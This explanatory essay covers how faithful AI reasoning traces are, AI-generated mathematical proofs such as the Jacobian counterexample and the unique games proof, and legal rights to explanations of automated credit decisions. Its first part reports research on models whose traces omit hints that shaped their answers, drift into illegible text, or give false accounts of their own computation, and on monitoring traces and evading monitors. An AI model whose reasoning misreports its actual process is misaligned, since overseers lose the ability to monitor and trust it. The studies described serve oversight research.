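Writing a trace helped the models a great deal, even when the trace was for a different maze. When models trained on shuffled traces found a correct route, the trace before it was never valid.

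Models trained on the right traces usually wrote valid traces, but did so less often on harder mazes. In a version with less training data, Valmeekam and colleagues tested mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. On the hardest mazes, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the correct routes followed a valid trace. Further training with rewards raised the accuracy of the model in the fourth row from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

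Trace length was not a reliable sign of effort either. A model trained on mazes without loops wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that kind (rank correlation 0.98), but on mazes with loops the correlation was 0.02.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a trace does not come from the meaning a reader finds in it. They suspect that consistency matters more, because shuffling a small share of the traces lowered a model's accuracy, while shuffling most or all of them raised it again. Traces may also help because a model makes a new pass through its layers for each word or word piece it writes, and later passes can use activations from earlier ones. The model could then work out a route in its activations while writing about a different maze.

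### When the answer depends on the text

The shuffled traces contained no information about the route, so the models trained on them had to learn to find it another way. Their success shows that models can solve these mazes without meaningful traces, but a model trained on meaningful traces may still use their content. The validity test is also strict, since a trace fails if it has one wrong step among thousands of words. A mathematician's notes with a single slip would fail too. A more direct test of whether a model uses its trace would be to change one step and see whether the route changes.

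In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that some tasks may be too hard for a model to do in its activations alone. They distinguish a trace that only justifies an answer from one that the model needs to calculate it. In earlier experiments, models had left out of their traces a hint that influenced their answers. When Emmons and colleagues made such information harder to use, the models had to work through it in the trace, where a reader could see it. The experiments with the Jacobian lens also fit this view, since removing part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states hurt its maths much less when it could write out its steps.

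A model's reasoning trace is better evidence for a long calculation than for a quick judgement, but even then it may leave out part of what influenced the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic cautioned against inferring what a model believed from its trace alone.

### Traces that are hard to read

Rewarding only the answer also lets a model drift away from ordinary language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Many of them, though not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Accuracy fell by about half when Jose kept only the readable parts of the traces, so the unreadable parts seem to have been useful. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were not correct more often.

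An unreadable passage could be a private shorthand for familiar ideas, or filler that helps only by giving the model more passes through its layers, as the shuffled traces may have done. Neither would involve a concept that people lack. Most traces of public models remain readable, and OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that most of the leading models they tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, through their traces.

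The public often can't read a model's original reasoning trace. When OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results in October 2026, it included what it called reasoning traces for ten of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that these are compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

### What a proof checker checks

A mathematical proof can be judged without knowing the trace behind it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement must be either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "if *A* then *B*". For example, "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" give "12 is even". Checking such a step only requires matching symbols, so a program can do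 it for millions of lines. Lean is a widely used language for writing proofs that a computer can check this way.

A computer check establishes that a formal statement is true, but people still have to make sure that it states the problem they meant. Somebody who reads the proof step by step can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, and may still not know why the result holds. Understanding why means having an idea that makes the result expected, and perhaps being able to use that idea on another problem. Mathematicians had succeeded to very different degrees at checking, following and understanding the results that AI produced in 2026.

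### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near a given point. If the Jacobian is never zero, inputs close together give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too.

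In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map of three numbers that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that, according to Alpöge, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and the AI system Claude Fable had done work that led to the map. They checked it with Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. The map turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

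(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A short calculation shows that the Jacobian is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5) all give the output (−0.25, 0, 0). The last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second input and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 for the third. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the rest in a few minutes.

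In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog *What's new*, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the map presented like this looks like "a massive miracle". The Jacobian of a map of this degree could contain about 1,300 terms that vary with the input, and here all of them cancel. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search is very unlikely to find such a map.

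Tao then set out a geometric account that removes most of the mystery. It is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), for instance, is the product of

- *t* − 1 and (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3)
- *t* − 2 and (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3)
- *t* − 3 and (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)

Three different pairs therefore have the same product, just as three different inputs gave the same output above. Different pairs that are close together still have different products. If the cubic's roots shift slightly to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.98, and the linear polynomial had a root near 1, it must now be *t* − 1.01. Doubling one polynomial and halving the other would also leave the product unchanged, so Tao fixes a quantity called the resultant at 1. This rules out the rescaling and ensures the two polynomials never share a root.

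Multiplication thus has both properties the counterexample needs, for reasons a student could understand. But its inputs are pairs of polynomials, while the conjecture is about maps whose inputs can be any three numbers. Tao keeps only the pairs whose product lies in a certain three-dimensional slice of the cubics. These pairs form a curved set, and a polynomial formula has to match them exactly with all triples of numbers. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and such a matching is possible for only one.

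Tao proved by calculation that the matching works. Where it could break down, two of the coefficients must satisfy *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *b* = 1, and so *c* = 1. A general theorem would have allowed up to six solutions, and Tao says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why the matching succeeds. He can follow every step and understands most of the idea, but for one part of the result he has only the calculation.

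Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the formulas more directly in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They found simple properties that account for which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear, but not for the numbers in front of them. Tao's construction produces those numbers, up to an easy change of variables, so whether they count as explained depends on the kind of explanation a mathematician wants.

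Roots and factors are centuries old, so the counterexample is an unexpected factor rather than a missing concept.

### A proof that experts could hardly read

The October release contained results on 372 open problems, and 42% of them came with complete proofs in Lean. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that, according to the conjecture, a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

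The constraints can be equations in clock arithmetic. On a clock with 13 positions, *x* − *y* = 3 and *y* − *z* = 4 imply *x* − *z* = 7, so *x* − *z* = 8 cannot also hold. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find by choosing one value and working out the others. According to the conjecture, if only 99% of them can hold together, then on a large enough clock it is hard to find values that satisfy even 1%. "Hard" means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

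The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. He quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the unique games conjecture for most of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and she had to ask the model GPT-6 Astra to assemble one basic claim from pieces scattered across the text. She called the new code at the centre of the paper "alien craziness". A code is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to expose errors.

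Three weeks later Moshkovitz was giving lectures on the proof. She had studied it with Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. The abstract of her talk, which Aaronson (2026) reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in her field, so she could now describe the alien construction as a familiar one with an addition. In a three-hour lecture in November she explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code gets past those points. She did not reach the proof's soundness analysis, and experts were still writing fuller accounts.

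Much of the early difficulty came from the writing. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes an observer who said that most of the papers were hard even for experts to read, but that Claude had produced a better version of the unique games proof on request. The observer expected people to understand the proofs eventually, but not quickly. OpenAI seems to agree that a correct proof is not enough. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published later in October with further results, it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for the correctness of another set of proofs but hopes that mathematicians will make the ideas behind them clear.

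Other AI proofs have been much easier to appreciate. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon as calling the argument in its model's solution to a famous problem of Paul Erdős "elegant and clever". Alon also told Scientific American that an AI proof of a 1970s conjecture about graphs was surprisingly short. A machine's proof need not be obscure, even when it solves a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

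### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute long before language models. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They reasoned that if some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a map containing it could be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps could. The smallest map that needed five colours therefore could not exist.

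The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, because nobody could survey all of it and they had to trust the computer as they would trust an experiment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier largely removed the doubt about correctness by having a proof checker verify the whole argument, but this did not make the proof easier to understand. People could follow the strategy, which other people had devised, but the case analysis was too long for anyone to check by hand.

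The Jacobian counterexample was the reverse, because anyone could follow the check on the first day but people understood the idea only later. With the unique games proof, specialists could at first neither follow the check nor understand the idea, although a computer had already confirmed the result. A long proof may have both an unfamiliar idea and too many cases to read.

### Trusting a proof and explaining how a model found it

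Mathematicians can rely on a result before they understand it. In November 2026 a start-up announced that it had used a Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it, because it had been checked in Lean and other experts had read and understood it. Some of them had already written an exposition. Aaronson expects understanding to matter for future work, since people who understand the ideas in the October proofs could apply them to new problems.

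Still, people can understand a proof without understanding how the model produced it. Tao's account explains why the counterexample works but not what led Claude Fable to those three formulas. The model might have used the factors of a cubic, or some pattern in its activations that nobody has described, and the counterexample would be equally correct. Mathematicians can leave that question open because they can check the result without the model. Banks and hospitals usually can't check a model's loan refusal or diagnosis this way, so how the model reached its answer matters much more there.

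## Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect

Somebody whose loan application fails may have a legal right to a reason, even if a model made the decision.

### Complex rules and strange rules

Selbst and Barocas argue that describing a model's rules helps people only when the rules would otherwise be too complex to follow. When a rule is clear but makes no sense, a description doesn't help, because the person already knows the rule and wants to know why it holds.

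One example comes from the legal scholar Pauline Kim. According to one study, employees who had installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Suppose an employer turned down an applicant for using the default browser. The employer could disclose this rule completely in one sentence, and the applicant would still not know whether it reflected anything real. An executive at the company behind the finding suggested that people who install a browser tend to make informed choices. That may be right, but explanations like this are easy to make up.

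People usually judge a disclosed rule by intuition, which works well when the rule is plainly wrong. One model for predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma would object. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, went to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert would not have known how to interpret it.

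People can also accept a wrong explanation because it seems intuitive. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. They disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and both versions sounded plausible until they looked it up.

They therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such records can show that the developers took care but not that a strange rule is right, and a rejected applicant may find the records no more satisfying than the rule itself.

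### What the law requires

When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

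A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. One Austrian court found this inadequate, and another asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

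An expert advising the second court thought she should get the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the calculation, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets must give it to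 a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The judges want an explanation that is semantic, short and faithful, and they assume that one exists. One does exist for a points system with a few factors. But for a model with hundreds of interacting factors, an explanation can't be both short and completely faithful, since Rao's theorem implies that a much simpler account must be wrong for some inputs. The ruling doesn't specify how wrong an explanation may be, or what a company should do if it can't give one. Since complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, the cautious reading is that such a company should not let the model make the decision.

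Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. When a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, whereas the GDPR's provision covers only fully automated ones. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

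It is less clear when people can use this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties attached to them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 already applies, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules don't apply yet. A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could therefore face a dispute over whether the lender's system counts as high-risk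 yet.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, they must state the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. A sample form lists two dozen possible reasons, such as "length of employment", and a lender that uses it properly is treated as complying. Selbst and Barocas quote official commentary that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Under the same commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

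In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, said in guidance that lenders may not use an algorithm if it is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the guidance.

### Forty factors and four reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on forty factors and lends to anyone who scores at least 80. The average successful applicant scores 100. One woman scores slightly below the average successful applicant on every factor, for a total of 78. The table shows where she lost the 22 points.

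| Factors | Points lost on each | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, length of employment, recent credit applications | 1 | 4 |
| Ten factors that depend on her neighbourhood | 0.5 | 5 |
| Twenty-six other factors | 0.5 | 13 |
| All forty | | 22 |

The lender sends her the first four factors as its reasons, and they are true. It scored her on them, each lowered her score more than any factor outside these four, and she would have got the loan if she had matched the average on any two of them.

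But these four reasons account for only 4 of the 22 points, or 18%. She would also have got the loan by matching the average on any four of the other 36 factors, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four. The letter also omits the effect of her neighbourhood. The ten factors that depend on it, such as local house prices, lowered her score more than the four stated reasons combined, but none of them is large enough to be listed. If these neighbourhood factors also tracked race, the letter would give her and her lawyer no reason to suspect it.

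Even the choice of the top four reasons depends on what the lender compares her with. Suppose income is worth up to 10 points, and she got 6 while the average successful applicant gets 7. She falls 1 point short of the average but 4 short of the maximum. A lender that measured from the maximum might therefore send her four different reasons than one that measured from the average. Selbst and Barocas note that the law gives no formal guidance on which comparison to use.

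Other short explanations would tell her more. "You were slightly below average on everything and missed by two points" is true and easy to understand, and it describes what happened better. The lender could also group the ten neighbourhood factors and report that where she lives lowered her score by 5 points. This is accurate here because the score is a simple sum. A cautious lender might still avoid grouping them, because the official commentary says reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and "where you live" was not one of them.

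A true reason can also mislead people about how to improve their outcome. Selbst and Barocas describe a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor examined in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had lived there for between a year and a half and about three and a half years got only 27, and it took seven and a half years to get back to 39. Somebody with two years at the same address who saw "length of residence" on a refusal letter would probably conclude that they should stay put, even though moving would have raised their score by 12 points.

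People have names for every factor in these examples. The difficulty comes from the number of factors and the odd shape of the residence rule.

### Telling people what would have changed the result

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations for applicants to follow, because they only have to understand one change and its effect. They also work when nobody can describe what happens inside the model, provided that its inputs have names. A neural network might combine income and debt into internal features that no one can interpret, but the lender could still find out by trial that £5,000 more income would have been enough. Counterfactuals are much less helpful for a diagnosis from an X-ray, because the inputs are pixels and the smallest change that reverses the result may look like noise.

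There are usually many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which one to report. Wachter and colleagues favour the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how one compares a year of employment with £1,000 of debt. A lender could instead report the change that is easiest for the applicant to make or most under their control. If it doesn't look for such a change, it may tell people that they would have got the loan if they had been older.

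Selbst and Barocas object that this approach helps people learn the rules but not judge whether they are fair. It treats the decision as given and makes the applicant responsible for changing. Wachter and colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to know the logic behind it.

Some credit websites let people see how changes would affect an estimated score. This can give users a fair idea of how a simple model works, but with a complex one they may infer a simple rule that the model doesn't follow and gain the same false confidence that explanations have produced in experiments. Selbst and Barocas worry that such tools could reassure people more than inform them.

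### Building models that people can follow

A lender can also avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is probably the best-known advocate of using such models for important decisions. Developers can limit the number of factors, cap the number of branches in a decision tree, or penalise complexity during training. They can also require each factor to push the score in only one direction, which would have ruled out the residence rule. Lenders have long built simple models, and Selbst and Barocas think this is likely because the law requires lenders to give reasons.

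This requires more of people than a counterfactual does, because somebody has to understand the whole model. But that person can then object to the model's rules, as doctors could with the rule about asthma.

According to Selbst and Barocas, the common belief among practitioners that simple models are less accurate doesn't rest on a rigorous definition of interpretability or on empirical studies. Dropping weak factors from a model can improve its accuracy, since those factors often reflect quirks in the training data. Rudin maintains that when the data consist of meaningful factors, the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is often negligible.

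Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, acknowledge that choosing an interpretable model sometimes means giving up accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather openly accept that loss than rely on explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, which they call "fool's gold".

The loss of accuracy from using a short list of named factors probably varies a lot with the task. A lender that cuts forty factors to ten may lose very little, but a model limited to such a list is unlikely to classify X-rays as well as a neural network does. A less accurate credit model may reject more applicants who would have repaid.

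A simple model can be easy to follow but hard to justify, as with a two-line rule about browsers and birdseed. In research on predicting reoffending, Rudin and colleagues avoided this problem by using only factors with an intuitive link to the outcome. But that restriction also excludes any factor whose link is real but unexpected.

### Checking results from outside

An auditor can check a model's outcomes without understanding how the model works. If a lender refused 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another, an auditor can find the gap from the decisions alone. Applicants couldn't find it from their refusal letters, because each applicant sees only their own result.

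The gap alone doesn't show that the lender did anything wrong, since the groups may differ in income or debt. The auditor has to decide which differences are legitimate grounds for refusal, which requires some knowledge of what the model relies on. Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and Regulation B sometimes bars lenders from collecting this information. They will find only the gaps they think to look for. A clean audit also doesn't give an individual applicant the reason for her refusal, which could be a mistake even if the overall rates are fair.

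Companies sometimes resist audits by arguing that their models are too complex for outsiders or contain trade secrets. One reply is that if a model really is opaque, its builders don't understand its calculations any better than a competent outsider would, so what Burrell calls a mismatch with human reasoning doesn't justify secrecy.

Programmers know the logic of the ordinary software they write, but an auditor might have to read a huge amount of code to learn it. Most of the complexity of a learned model is instead in its weights, which nobody wrote. The code that trains the model is often fairly short and uses standard, publicly available libraries, so an auditor can concentrate on that code, on how the company collected and cleaned its data, and on the model's predictions. The company also has fewer original methods to protect.

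This argument is convincing for the weights, but insiders have other advantages. They know which data they threw out, which earlier versions failed and what customers have complained about. They can also record and change a model's activations. Without doing so, Anthropic's researchers would have had only Claude's false account of how it adds. The training data may be a company's most valuable secret, and it also contains other people's personal details.

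The difficulty of understanding an algorithm is a poor reason to keep it secret, but auditors will only be able to examine it as well as insiders can if they get similar access. The Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets suggests one way to provide that access, since it lets a company show the material to an authority without publishing it.

### Keeping opaque models out of some decisions

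A bank or public body can avoid having to explain an opaque model by not using one. Some legal scholars have proposed ruling out such models under certain conditions. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model favours applicants with certain musical tastes, which correlate with both good job performance and membership of a legally protected group. If the employer can't explain why musical taste predicts performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really detecting group membership. Kim would likewise make a model illegal if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can sensibly explain the relationships it relies on.

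Selbst and Barocas reply that musical taste might reflect some other, unidentified trait that improves performance. A test based on whether people can tell a convincing story about a rule would ban strange but valid rules and allow bad rules that come with a good story.

A ban also means that something else must make the decision, often a person whose stated reasons may not be the real ones either. How much is lost depends on the replacement. A bank that returns to a points system with ten factors may lose a little accuracy, but it can describe the whole system in a letter. If a hospital gives up a network that finds cancers its doctors miss, some patients will go undiagnosed.
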